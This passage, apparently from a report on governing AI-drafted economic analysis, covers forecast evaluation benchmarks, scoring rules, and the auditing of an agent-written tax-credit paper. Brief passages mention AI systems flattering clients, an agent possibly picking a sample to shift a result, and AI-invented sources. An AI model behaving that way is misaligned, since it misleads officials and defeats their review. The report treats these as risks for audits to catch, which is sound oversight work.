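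Forecasts of rare events are even harder to judge. In *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data*, Sikand and Zhang (2026) combined 4,356 indicators with 2,500 thresholds to get almost 11 million rules for spotting a US recession from GDP figures as first published. Of these, 137,457 found all 12 recessions from 1947 to 2021 without a false alarm. Sikand and Zhang chose two of them by comparing how early and how consistently each rule gave its signal. But 12 recessions are too few to show which of the 137,457 rules will catch the next one. There was no recession from 2022 to 2025, so data from those years could only test the rules for false alarms.

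A single episode can also dominate a record that spans several years. The Czech National Bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* compares one-year-ahead inflation forecasts made at 19 quarterly dates. The typical error was 5.28 percentage points for OpenAI's o1, 5.48 for the bank's core model, 6.19 for xAI's Grok 2 and 6.63 for financial analysts. The language models' forecasts came from a backtest, so they may have benefited from lookahead bias. The eight quarters of high inflation from spring 2021 to early 2023 account for about 95% of o1's total squared error and 99% of the core model's, so the ranking depends almost entirely on one inflation surge. As inflation returned to target, the core model's typical error was 0.50 points and o1's was 1.81.

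### Deciding what counts as the outcome

Revisions to economic data can change which forecast looks more accurate. Suppose the drafting system forecasts investment growth of 4% and the economists forecast 2%. The economists are closer if the first release is 2.5%, but the system is closer if that figure is later revised to 4.5%. Staff should decide which figure to use before they see either one. The first release suits a nowcast that officials use to anticipate that release, while a later revision is better for judging how well a forecast described the economy.

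Even whether a recession occurred can depend on which vintage of GDP data is used. Sikand and Zhang cite earlier research in which some US recessions appeared or disappeared as GDP estimates changed. From 1979 to 2021, the committee that officially dates US recessions announced them an average of 6.3 months after they began.

When a forecast prompts a policy that makes it wrong, scoring it against the outcome can favour a forecaster with worse reasoning. Suppose the system forecasts in March 2027 that investment will fall by 6% over the next year. In response, the ministry brings a planned tax credit forward to July 2027, and investment falls by only 1%. A forecaster who had said −1% for no good reason would get a perfect score. A gloomy forecast can also cause the fall it predicts, if banks read it and lend less.

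Staff can reduce this problem by recording which policies each forecast assumes and by giving more weight to forecasts over periods too short for a new policy to have much effect. They can't remove it, since nobody can observe what would have happened to investment if the ministry had ignored the warning.

Forecasts that depend on an assumed path raise a similar difficulty. Suppose the system forecasts inflation of 2.1% in a year's time if the policy rate stays at 3%. The central bank raises the rate to 4%, and inflation comes in at 1.6%. The half-point gap doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because the rate didn't stay at 3%. If staff had also filed a forecast of, say, 1.7% inflation with the rate at 4%, they could score that one and find an error of 0.1 points.

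Without such a forecast, they can rerun an archived copy of the system on the original data and give it the rate path that actually occurred. The copy must have no access to the web, and even then the test overstates the system's skill. Central banks raise rates in response to news about the economy, so the actual path contains information that no forecaster had at the time. In the Czech inflation test, the bank didn't know what o1 and Grok 2 had assumed about interest rates and exchange rates, so nobody can tell whether the models' errors came from a poor understanding of inflation or a wrong guess about policy.

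The tax credit's predicted effect is the difference between two conditional forecasts, one with the credit and one without. Only one of those conditions can come true, so the actual difference can never be observed and used to score the prediction.

### LiveMacroEval

Nowcasts avoid part of the delay because the official figure arrives within weeks. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* uses this short delay in a live test called LiveMacroEval. Four agents with web search estimated 16 US indicators every hour until each official release, with releases falling between 1 December 2025 and 5 May 2026. The indicators cover production, spending and prices, jobs, and housing. The agents ran on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. They could not have memorised or looked up the official figures, which did not yet exist.

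The main benchmark was the consensus, the median forecast of the professional economists Bloomberg surveys. The researchers also used nowcasts from five regional Federal Reserve banks and ARIMA, a simple statistical model that extrapolates a series from its own past.

The researchers designed two scores. The LiveMacro Score weights each indicator by how strongly it moves share prices. They used 2,163 past release times to estimate how the price of futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, reacts when a figure differs from the consensus. An inflation figure one standard deviation above the consensus lowered the price by about 0.11%. Suppose the consensus is 3.0%, an agent's last nowcast is 3.2%, and past surprises have a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The agent's nowcast then implies a surprise of two standard deviations and a price fall of about 0.22%, while the consensus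 always implies no price change.

The researchers compared these predictions with the actual price change from 5 minutes before the release to 30 minutes after it. With *E* as the sum of squared errors over all releases,

score = (*E* of consensus − *E* of agent) ÷ (*E* of consensus + *E* of agent).

A positive score means the agent did better than the consensus. The table also gives the scores the researchers got using the median nowcast from the day before the release.

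| Forecaster | Last nowcast before release | Median nowcast, day before |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 | −0.017 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | −0.132 |
| ARIMA | −0.118 | −0.118 |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | −0.168 |

GPT-5's +0.004 corresponds to a squared error about 0.8% lower than the consensus's, so the two are tied. The researchers' main confidence intervals allow for uncertainty in the price reactions but treat the releases as fixed. Each agent has at most 77 releases, from fifteen monthly indicators and one quarterly indicator over five target months, so the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest. The comparison with ARIMA favors the agents because ARIMA made its forecast at the start of each window and never updated it.

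The agents don't seem to have copied the consensus. Their last nowcasts typically differed from it by 0.42 standard deviations of past surprises, and the gap did not shrink as the release approached.

The LiveBetting Score simulates bets on Polymarket, a website where people trade on future events. Every hour, the researchers placed an imaginary dollar on the range that contained the agent's nowcast. If the market price implied a 25% chance for that range, the dollar bought four shares, worth $4 in total if the nowcast was right and nothing if it was wrong. An agent gained most when it was right about a range with a low market price. On GDP, all four agents made money and three beat the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, but the New York Fed's nowcast beat all four. On unemployment, the best agent beat the Chicago Fed. On consumer prices, the Cleveland Fed and the consensus beat every agent.

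These returns are less solid than they look. GPT-5's nowcasts for one GDP window produced 1,423 hourly bets, all settled by a single official figure. Hourly updates show how an agent responds to news, but they don't add outcomes.

On average, the agents beat the consensus on only four of the 16 indicators: a survey of manufacturers, existing home sales, building permits and industrial production. Consumer prices, retail sales and the price index that the Federal Reserve targets accounted for 87% of their average shortfall. The best agent for each indicator beat the consensus on 12 of the 16, but the researchers chose that agent after seeing the results. If four agents each had an independent 50% chance of beating the consensus on any indicator, the best agent for each would beat it on about 15 of the 16.

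An agent's ranking also depends on the choice of score. Qwen3-235B had the best LiveMacro Score on housing, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did consistently well on housing by ordinary error in the February and March releases. Inflation and the manufacturing survey carry 61% of the weight in the LiveMacro Score, while orders for durable goods, the indicator closest to the ministry's interest in machinery, carry only 0.3%, so an agent could forecast investment very badly with almost no effect on its score.

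In July and August 2026 the researchers tested other designs with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A single agent scored −0.080, while a team in which one agent researched, another verified and a third coordinated them scored +0.020. The single agent predicted surprises that were too large, averaging 0.97 standard deviations when the actual ones averaged 0.62, and got their direction right only 38% of the time. The team's predicted surprises averaged 0.26 and had the right direction 54% of the time. Since 54% is close to chance and the test covered only two months of releases, a few important releases could explain the positive score. It is still sensible to stay close to the consensus unless there is strong evidence for departing from it.

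LiveMacroEval is good evidence that language model agents could roughly match professional nowcasters on US data by early 2026. The models it tested have since had several successors, which may well do better.

### The Czech comparison

*AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*, a lecture the Czech National Bank's governor gave at Kyoto University, covers the random forest described earlier. The model's average error in nowcasting GDP was 0.22 percentage points, against 0.21 for the bank's economists. This is a rare comparison between a machine and a central bank's own staff under live conditions, though it provides no evidence about language models. The model ran without human intervention, according to EconoTimes. The governor predicted that it would soon outperform the economists.

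The comparison began in 2023, so it can cover at most about 15 quarters. If the gap between the two errors has a standard deviation of 0.1 points from quarter to quarter, which is a guess, the average gap has a margin of error of about 0.05 points. The machine could therefore be slightly better than the economists or worse by 25% of their average error. With the same standard deviation, confirming a true difference of 0.01 points would take 784 quarters.

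If the bank models the economists used included the random forest, the two sets of forecasts were not independent, and the economists' result partly reflects the random forest's output. This hardly matters for routine nowcasts, because a model that runs on its own and performs this close to a team of economists is useful whichever is more accurate.

### Why nowcasting skill may not carry over

A nowcast mostly requires finding and combining information that already exists. Most of the prices behind US inflation for March 2026, for example, were on display in shops and at petrol stations before the official figure was published. GPT-5's estimate of that figure rose from about 2.7% to about 3% on 8 April, after a report that gasoline stocks had fallen more than expected and the release of Federal Reserve minutes that mentioned inflation risks. The official figure two days later was 3.3%. The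 researchers linked the rise to the report and the minutes afterwards, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

A system can't find the prices of March 2028 by searching, because they depend on shocks that haven't happened yet and on how governments and central banks respond to them. ECB economists describe the extreme swings of the pandemic as "almost impossible to forecast in real time". A system that quickly collects early indicators has no obvious advantage in predicting such shocks.

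Even ordinary statistical methods rank differently at different forecast horizons. In *Random Forest as a Model for Czech Forecasting*, Gawthorpe found that a random forest outperformed the Czech finance ministry and central bank one step ahead but did about as well as they did over the next four quarters. In *Nowcasting GDP using machine learning methods*, Kant, Pick and de Winter (2024) tested several methods on Dutch GDP from 1992 to 2018. Random forests were best for forecasts and nowcasts, while a dynamic factor model, which summarises many indicators in a few common trends, was best for quarters that had ended but had no official figure yet.

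*Nowcasting Czech GDP in Real Time* reports a counterexample, in which a dynamic factor model built for nowcasting matched the central bank's official forecasts up to six quarters ahead. This shows that the skill can last relative to other forecasters, but matching the official forecast is a low bar if nobody can forecast much that far ahead.

Estimating a policy's effect is a different task from forecasting. A model could use company profits to predict investment well, since the two usually rise together, but be unable to estimate how firms respond to a tax credit. It could also estimate that response exactly and still get total investment wrong because of a war.

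### What staff can check early

Some tests give results long before the outcomes do, or make better use of the few outcomes available.

| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered in advance | That nobody picked or changed the forecast afterwards | That the forecast was any good |
| Frozen model versions | That the whole record belongs to one system | How the next version will perform |
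| Simple benchmarks | That a system is much worse than an easy rule | A small advantage over that rule |
| Probability forecasts with a proper score | Severe overconfidence, within about two years | Small differences in skill |
| Accounting identities | That a set of forecasts cannot all be right | Which of them is wrong |
| Coherence across related questions | That some probabilities contradict others | That consistent probabilities are accurate |
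| Unpredictable revisions | That the system reacts too slowly or too strongly to news | That its forecasts are at the right level |
| Simulated economies | Whether the system can recover an effect that staff built in | Whether the real economy works like the simulation |

#### Registration, frozen versions and benchmarks

A registered forecast needs to record the model version and prompt, as a registered analysis plan does, along with a timestamp, the tools, the data vintage, the assumed policies and the scoring rule. Staff can archive an open model and run it for years, but a supplier can withdraw a commercial one. When a new version of a commercial model arrives, the ministry should therefore have both versions forecast the same quarters for as long as possible. If an agent searches the web, its forecasts can change even when the model is frozen, because the pages it finds will change.

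The benchmark can be as simple as "investment will grow at its average rate of the past ten years". It should receive its data at the same time as the system does. Otherwise, the comparison has the same flaw as LiveMacroEval's comparison with ARIMA.

#### Scoring probabilities

A proper scoring rule is one that gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the probability it actually believes. The simplest is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose the system gives a 70%, 20%, 40% and 10% chance that investment will fall in each of four quarters, and it falls only in the first. The average score is

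(0.09 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01) ÷ 4 = 0.075.

A benchmark that says 25% every time would score about 0.19.

To see why the rule is proper, suppose the true chance of a fall is 70%. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 90% gives 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, so exaggeration makes the score worse. If the score were the plain distance between *p* and *o*, the forecaster would do best by reporting 100%, which would have an expected score of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for reporting 70%.

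Ranges allow a quicker test. If a system's ranges contain the outcome 80% of the time, as claimed, and misses are independent, the chance of four or fewer hits in eight quarters is only about 6%. For a badly overconfident system whose ranges contain the outcome 40% of the time, the chance is 83%. Eight quarters are therefore enough for a reasonable test of whether a system badly overstates its certainty, though too few to rank two decent forecasters. Some central bank models already forecast the full range of possible outcomes. Blaha (2026) does this for Czech inflation and its components, and reports gains over conventional linear benchmarks.

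#### Identities and coherence

GDP equals private consumption plus investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. If a system's forecasts for these components don't add up to its GDP forecast, there is an error that can be found before the outcomes are known. Fixed code can check for this, but it has to allow for inflation-adjusted series, whose components don't always add up exactly.

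The explanations that GPT-5 wrote for its nowcasts in mid-2026 show why such checks should cover more than arithmetic. LiveMacroEval recomputed 652 calculations from them and found that 93.4% were right to within 2%. In one explanation, GPT-5 started from quarterly GDP of $24,066 billion, applied growth of 1.3% at an annual rate and got $24,379 billion. The multiplication is correct, but growth of 1.3% a year adds only about 0.3% in a quarter, which gives $24,144 billion. GPT-5 then adjusted its figure down ("shave modestly") and reported $24,050 billion, which is below the starting level and turned a forecast of slow growth into one of decline. Converting the reported level back into a growth rate would have caught the error.

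Probabilities must also satisfy identities. Suppose the system gives a 40% chance that interest rates will rise. It also puts the chance that investment will fall at 60% if rates rise and 30% if they don't. The overall chance that investment will fall must then be 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 42%. If the system answers 25% when asked directly for that chance in a new session, at least one of its four numbers is wrong.

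Some contradictions make forecasts less accurate whatever happens. If a system gives a 70% chance that investment will fall and, asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't, changing the answers to 60% and 40% lowers the total Brier score by 0.02 in either case. But a system that always answers 50% to both questions is also coherent, and its forecasts are useless.

#### Revisions to forecasts

A forecaster that uses news well shouldn't be able to predict how its own forecast will change. If it expects to cut its forecast next month, it should cut it now. Suppose the system's forecast of investment growth for late 2028 falls from 3.0% to 2.6%, then 2.2%, then 1.8% in successive months. Three cuts could be chance, but if the same pattern appears across many series, the system is responding to bad news too slowly. Changes that tend to reverse suggest it overreacts.

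A language model's answers vary from run to run, which can look like overreaction. If nothing has happened and each month's answer is the same forecast plus independent noise, successive changes have a correlation of −0.5. Staff should therefore average many runs each month to shrink the noise. A system that never changes its forecast would pass a test for correlated changes, so staff should also check that it responds to important news.

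#### Simulated economies

Staff write the rules of a simulated economy, including how firms respond to a tax credit. They give the system 30 years of artificial data and ask for a forecast and an estimate of the credit's effect. To check the answers, they run the economy forward twice, with and without the credit, which is impossible in a real country. They can also generate 196 separate histories in an afternoon, so sample size is no longer a problem. The sycophancy test used simulated data to keep the truth fixed while the brief changed, and here staff use the same method to measure forecasting skill.

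The weak point is the choice of rules, because if the simulation always follows one textbook model, the system may recognise the model and recall its properties. Simulating several different economies, including one in which firms' behaviour changes halfway through, makes that harder. A system that fails in all of them probably shouldn't estimate the real credit's effects. Success shows that a system can handle the mathematics, but it still needs evidence about real firms to estimate how they will respond.

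### Training on outcomes

Developers can use outcomes to train a forecasting model as well as to judge it. They give the model questions with known answers, ask it for probabilities, score those with a proper scoring rule, and adjust the model to make the reasoning that led to better scores more likely. This is attractive for alignment because the reward depends on what happened, whereas training on human approval can teach a model to say what the client likes.

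Scoring forecasts against outcomes works best when there are many outcomes and they arrive quickly. The 16 indicators in LiveMacroEval produce about 184 figures a year, and other countries' data add more. Developers need this many because a single outcome can favor the worse forecast. If the true chance of a fall in investment is 70% and no fall occurs, the correct forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49, while a poor forecast of 20% gets 0.04, and lower scores are better. Training on that case alone would push the model toward the poor forecast, and only averaging over many cases corrects this.

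A developer can't reward a two-year forecast made in December 2026 until early 2029, long after it has moved on to another model. It can never reward an estimate of a tax credit's effect this way, because that effect is never directly observed. Training will therefore consist mostly of questions that resolve within days or months, and it is hard to establish whether the skill transfers to longer horizons without waiting for the same slow outcomes. Past events would supply plenty of long-range questions, but a model whose training data includes the results can earn the reward by recalling them.

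Rewards based on outcomes also create a problem when people act on the forecasts, because a forecast can score well by causing the outcome it predicts. If a widely read forecast of falling investment makes banks cautious and investment falls as a result, training would reward the forecast that helped cause the fall. Developers can limit this by training on forecasts that were kept sealed until the outcome was known.

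Developers can train a model on faster substitutes for the outcome, but each has its own bias. Training a model to match its own later forecasts gives a reward within months, but passes on any error that the later forecasts share. Training it to match the professional consensus only reproduces that consensus at lower cost. Simulated economies supply unlimited outcomes, including the effects of policies, but the model also learns whatever their designers assumed. A model trained in economies where firms always respond strongly to tax credits would learn to expect a strong response to the minister's tax credit too.

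## Auditing a paper and assigning responsibility for it

Because the outcomes will be known so late, the ministry has to judge the tax-credit paper by how its staff and the drafting system produced it. An auditor reconstructs that work, repeats part of it, ranks the errors by their effect on the advice, and reports to the official who will sign the paper.

### The records an audit needs

An auditor can't recover a deleted prompt or an unsaved regression, so staff have to set up record-keeping before the work begins.

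| Record | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The client's original request and the brief that the agent received | Whether a preferred answer reached the agent |
| The exact model version, settings, standing instructions and tools | Whether anyone can still repeat the work on the same system |
| Every prompt and reply, including abandoned sessions | Whether someone kept asking until the answer improved |
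| The data as retrieved, with their provenance records, and all the code | Whether the figures follow from the data |
| Every run, including discarded ones | What else the paper could have reported |
| Every human edit, with a name and a time | Whether someone added a claim that no calculation supports |

Software can save all of this automatically, but it can't save people's reasons. The British government's AQuA Book recommends recording those in separate logs of assumptions and decisions. According to the Government Analysis Function, an entry in the assumptions log should describe the assumption, estimate its effect and reliability, and give the date and the reason. It should also name the person who made the assumption and the person who signed it off.

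Human edits are easy to overlook. Suppose the agent writes that the credit "would recover about 42% of its cost", and an official changes "about" to "at least" the night before the meeting. The data and code are still correct, so only the document's saved history shows that nobody calculated the new claim.

### The order of the checks

The audit has six steps.

1. Compare the client's request with the brief that the agent received.
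2. Rerun the code on the archived data and compare every output with the paper.
3. Compare the code with the analysis plan, one choice at a time.
4. Read the discarded runs.
5. Give the same brief to the same model version in ten new sessions and note which choices it makes.
6. Compare each sentence of the summary with the numbers behind it.

The second step may take a computer a few minutes, while the third can take an economist days. The AQuA Book separates *verification*, which means checking whether the analysis meets its specification, from *validation*, which means checking whether it suits its purpose. A paper can pass verification but fail validation if, for example, it correctly estimates the effect of a credit for machines when the minister intends to announce one that also covers buildings.

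The fifth step shows whether an important choice was typical of the system. If the paper's run used one comparison group and nine of the ten new runs use another, the auditor should find out why. If the supplier has withdrawn the model version, the auditor cannot carry out this step and should note that in the audit report.

### Two errors in the tax-credit paper

Suppose the brief also contained a rule that the ministry will support the credit if its net cost over five years is at most €6 billion. The draft puts the cost at €10 billion and the recovered share at 42%, which makes the net cost €5.8 billion, so it recommends the credit. The auditor finds two errors.

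The first is an old data vintage. The agent used September's investment figures although the statistical office had published new ones in November. The new figures are 1% higher, which raises the cost of the credit to €10.1 billion.

The second mistake is in the sample. The plan called for all firms, including those that later closed, but the agent combined the tax file with a current business register, which removed every firm that no longer existed. The auditor finds the mistake by comparing the 40,000 firms in the tax file with the 33,000 used in the regression. Rerunning the code doesn't reveal it, because the code removes the same firms and gives 42% again. With all the firms included, the credit recovers 35% of its cost.

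| Version of the paper | Cost | Share recovered | Net cost | Advice under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As drafted | €10.0 billion | 42% | €5.8 billion | Support |
| With the new investment figures only | €10.1 billion | 42% | €5.9 billion | Support |
| With all firms only | €10.0 billion | 35% | €6.5 billion | Do not support |
| With both corrections | €10.1 billion | 35% | €6.6 billion | Do not support |

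Only the missing firms change the advice, so the auditor ranks that error above the old data vintage. Neither error changes the answer to the minister's original question, since the credit doesn't pay for itself in any version, so that answer alone can't show which error matters more. The auditor therefore needs a list of every conclusion that someone might act on before ranking errors.

Errors that are harmless individually can matter together. If three mistakes each understate the cost by €0.1 billion, correcting them all raises the draft's net cost from €5.8 billion to €6.1 billion, which is above the limit. The auditor should correct every error, however small, and then rerun the whole analysis.

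An invented source deserves a high rank among the audit's findings even if removing it changes none of the paper's numbers. It shows that the earlier checks failed, so the auditor has to assume they missed other problems too.

The discarded runs help explain the missing firms. If the agent first analysed all 40,000 firms, got 35%, and only then switched to the smaller sample, it may have chosen that sample to get a different result, and its other choices need a closer look. If it never ran the full sample, an accident is more likely. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence either way.

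### What the sign-off states

"Reviewed and approved" tells a minister nothing about what anyone reviewed. The AQuA Book recommends an assurance statement, which briefly describes the checks and any known limitations. If staff ran out of time, the statement should admit it. The book also suggests a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the analysis. For the corrected tax-credit paper, the statement could read:

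> The central estimate of the net cost is €6.6 billion, above the €6 billion limit. The cost could be between €5.2 billion and €8.0 billion, depending on how strongly firms respond, so the credit might still meet the limit. An AI system wrote the code and the first draft. An economist who did not work on the paper recomputed every figure and compared the code with the plan. Nobody outside the ministry has reviewed the estimate of extra output per euro of investment. This paper should not be used after June 2027, or for a credit that covers buildings.

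Two named people would sign it, the reviewer for the checks and a senior official for the decision to rely on them.

### Who can review the work

The AQuA Book calls the independent checker the *assurer*. It describes analyst and assurer as jobs for people, with one individual accountable for each. An economist who briefs an agent and reads through its output is therefore best seen as the analyst, even if the agent wrote all the code, and someone else has to be the assurer.

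A separate reviewer may still be ineffective. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks for "effective challenge" of their models, which depends on the reviewer's incentives, competence and influence. A junior economist who reports to the official promoting the tax credit may have the competence but lacks the incentives and influence.

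A second AI model is a good checker when there is something definite to check against. It can compare 200 figures with their provenance records, or the code with the plan, and a person can quickly confirm any problem it flags. It is less reliable on matters of judgement, such as whether a comparison group is suitable, because it may have learned the same misconceptions as the first model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured such shared errors across more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would match only a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. The test questions were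 much simpler than an economic paper, so the 60% figure can't be applied to one.

Suppose the drafting model and the checking model each misjudge 10% of choices. If their errors are independent, the checker misses a tenth of the drafter's errors, so both are wrong on 1% of choices. If their errors are correlated and the checker misses half of the drafter's errors, both are wrong on 5% of choices.

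Human reviewers have a different weakness. They can become less careful when a draft is well written. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 758 management consultants. The researchers designed one business problem that GPT-4 would probably get wrong, because the spreadsheet seemed complete but interview notes contained details that changed the answer. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those without it. A current model might well notice the details. But as errors become rarer, reviewers get less practice at finding them and have less reason to expect any.

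A ministry can measure how well its reviewers find errors by planting some. Britain's energy department already trains staff on a deliberately sabotaged model, according to the Government Analysis Function. For the tax-credit paper, a colleague could put ten errors into a copy of the draft, such as a wrong vintage or a dropped group of firms, and give it to a reviewer who doesn't know where they are. If the reviewer finds six of the ten, the detection rate is about 60%. If they also find nine real errors, the paper probably contained about 15 (9 ÷ 0.6), so about six remain.

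The estimate is rough because, with only ten planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%, which implies between about 10 and 34 real errors. It also assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. Even so, if a reviewer finds only two of the ten, that shows the review offers little protection.

### Who answers for the result

The current AQuA Book, dated 1 July 2025, replaced the 2015 edition. It is guidance under the UK Government's wider standard for analysis, *Government functional standard GovS 010*, last updated in August 2025. Both use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Independent checking of all analysis is a "shall", but keeping the assumptions log is only a "should", so a department can skip the log if it explains why. Skipping it is harder to defend when an agent has made dozens of choices that nobody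 remembers.

The 2025 edition has new guidance on AI, which it usually treats as a "black box", a model whose inner workings people can't see or easily explain. The guidance puts more weight on the design of the analysis, experts' checks of the output, and regular tests that the model still behaves as expected. This suits a model that produces a number for an analyst. The book offers less on agents that also pick the method and write the paper. For those, its general rules on roles and logs are more useful than its AI guidance.

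Those rules define four roles. For the tax credit, the minister's office is the commissioner, which sets the question and must respect the limits of the answer. The lead economist is the analyst, and a colleague is the assurer. A senior official is the approver, who examines the evidence from the analyst and the assurer and signs. If a consulting firm does the analysis, the department is still accountable for meeting the book's requirements. In Britain, the accounting officer, who answers for a department's spending, is ultimately responsible for having such checks in place.

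A group of central banks from the Americas, including those of Brazil, Canada, Mexico and the United States, makes similar proposals in the BIS report *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025). The report recommends ten actions, including a senior AI committee, an inventory of AI tools, regular monitoring and a process for reporting incidents. It also adapts the "three lines of defence" that banks use to manage risk. In a finance ministry, the first line would be the economists who use the drafting system and are responsible for its risks, the second would be a unit that sets standards and challenges the economists' risk assessments, and the third would be internal audit.

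The most useful proposals for a drafting system are more specific. The BIS report advises central banks to treat AI output as a draft for expert review, to disclose their use of AI, and to forbid staff to publish AI-generated documents without proper review, even when the work is urgent. It also advises them to use only AI results that they can explain. A ministry can't follow this last advice literally, because nobody can fully explain why a language model chose a particular word, but it can require every number to come from code that an economist can read and explain.

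The report is from January 2025, when agents did much less of the analysis, and it focuses on risks to the institution, such as leaks of confidential data. A paper could satisfy most of the report's controls and still depend on the wrong sample of firms.

A signature at the end may also come too late. Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, argues that using AI only to support decisions is less reassuring than it seems. Even if a board takes every decision itself, AI has already influenced the result if it determines which risks and scenarios the board sees. Formal responsibility can then be clear even though nobody can explain how the bank reached its assessment.

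To make responsibility traceable, Mustacchi proposes that whenever AI plays a material part in an analysis, the institution should be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they identified, whether anyone questioned or overrode the result, and who took responsibility for using it.

Boards have always relied on staff work that they couldn't reconstruct, but a governor can ask an economist why she left out a scenario. A model's answer to the same question may be made up. AI does make work easier to reconstruct in one way, because an agent's logs can preserve every step, while few economists record each regression they try.

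Records also don't show whether reviewers had the power to reject results. If a ministry's log lists 200 AI drafts and no rejected results, the drafts may have been excellent, or the reviewers may have approved whatever they received. One way to find out is to plant errors in some drafts and see whether the reviewers catch them.

### Contracts with consultants

When a consulting firm writes the paper, most of the records belong to the firm unless the contract says otherwise. For the report described earlier, Deloitte refunded Australia's employment department just over A$97,000 on a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department still paid more than three quarters of the price.

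The department had hired Deloitte through the government's panel of management advisers, as a letter from the Department of Finance shows. The panel's standard documents now require the client to choose whether to allow AI. If the client allows it, the firm must explain which systems it will use, how and to what extent. The firm may use only systems the client has approved, and it must check the quality of their output and keep detailed records, according to the Department of Finance.

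The last requirement is the most valuable. Deloitte disclosed its use of AI in the Western Australian report, but the report still contained false references. A client who knows AI was used can be careful, but needs records to check the work. A ministry could attach its own list of required audit records to the contract and withhold part of the fee until it receives them.

Australia also has model AI clauses for government contracts, which require sellers to keep banned AI systems out of their supply chains as well as their own work, according to Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses*. This matters for economic analysis because a consulting firm may pass the modelling to a smaller one.

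A clause protecting government data in language models took effect on 19 October 2026 for contracts of the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government. It overrides a supplier's conflicting terms of service and requires contractors to report material violations within 72 hours. But it does not apply when a contractor uses a language model only in its own internal systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A consultant who uses their consultancy's own system to draft a report could therefore be outside the clause, so the client would need a separate one.

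### Pressure from clients before language models

Ministers wanted favourable numbers long before language models existed, and official forecasts have tended to be favourable. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts from 33 countries with outcomes. On average, budget balance forecasts were too optimistic by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. In an economy of €1 trillion, the three-year error is €15 billion, more than the whole cost of the tax credit.

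The bias was larger in booms, and larger still in euro area countries, which had promised to keep their deficits below a limit. This pattern suggests political pressure, whereas an average error alone could come from unexpected recessions. A government can bring its projected deficit under such a limit by forecasting more growth. The ministry's €6 billion rule creates the same temptation, because assuming a slightly stronger response from firms can turn a rejection into an approval.

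Chile was an exception. In the early 2000s it began asking panels of outside experts to estimate the economy's trend growth and the long-run price of copper, which largely determine how much its budget rule allows the government to spend. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not too optimistic, even in booms.

Other countries have set up *independent fiscal councils*, public bodies that produce or check budget forecasts separately from the finance ministry. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2019) found that countries with a council had more accurate and less optimistic fiscal forecasts and complied better with their fiscal rules. Governments that already wanted honest forecasts may have been more willing to create a council, so the councils may not account for the whole difference.

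Britain's council, the Office for Budget Responsibility, has produced the official forecasts since 2010. It also examines the government's estimate of what each tax measure will cost and publishes a rating of how uncertain the estimate is. Although it is independent, it repeatedly overestimated productivity growth during the 2010s. A council can remove a motive for optimism, but its economists can still make the same errors as other forecasters.

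Several of these arrangements would work for AI-drafted papers. Following Chile's example, outside economists could set the range for the multiplier before the drafting system runs, so that neither the minister's office nor the model controls the most contestable number. A council could also hold the archived audit file, run the slanted-brief test itself and rate the uncertainty of the result. Publishing past forecast errors would work without any changes.

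The protections that keep people independent do not carry over to a model, because a model has no fixed term of office. The people who control the brief, the model settings and the archive therefore have to be independent. If a council checks a ministry's paper with the model that drafted it, the council is less useful as a second opinion.

### Changes made by suppliers

A ministry that keeps its brief, data and code the same can still get different results if the supplier changes the model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June version. Part of the drop occurred because the later version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. Both models are now obsolete, but an instruction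 that a ministry relies on could similarly stop working after an update.

The BIS report warns that providers may change their terms of service and privacy policies without notice, and advises central banks to review them periodically. A ministry can ask for dated model versions, advance notice of changes and a period when both the old and new versions are available.

It can also test for unannounced changes by giving the system the same neutral brief and the same frozen data 30 times each month. If the estimates vary as much as in the earlier sycophancy example, the difference between two months has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the test would catch a large change in the recovered share but miss a small one. Counting how often the system chooses each comparison group could reveal a change in method before it affects the average noticeably.

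Many institutions also depend on the same few AI suppliers. Koopman (2026), in *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI*, reports this concern about British businesses and public services. If ten ministries use the same model to estimate a multiplier and their errors have an average correlation of 0.6, the formula used earlier for related forecasts gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6 independent estimates. Officials who hear ten similar estimates at an international meeting could easily mistake them for strong evidence.

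### Suppliers' interests

The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan stated that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. In October 2026 an opposition member of parliament asked for the evidence. A minister replied that the figure came from a 2023 report that Google had commissioned from the consultancy Public First (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

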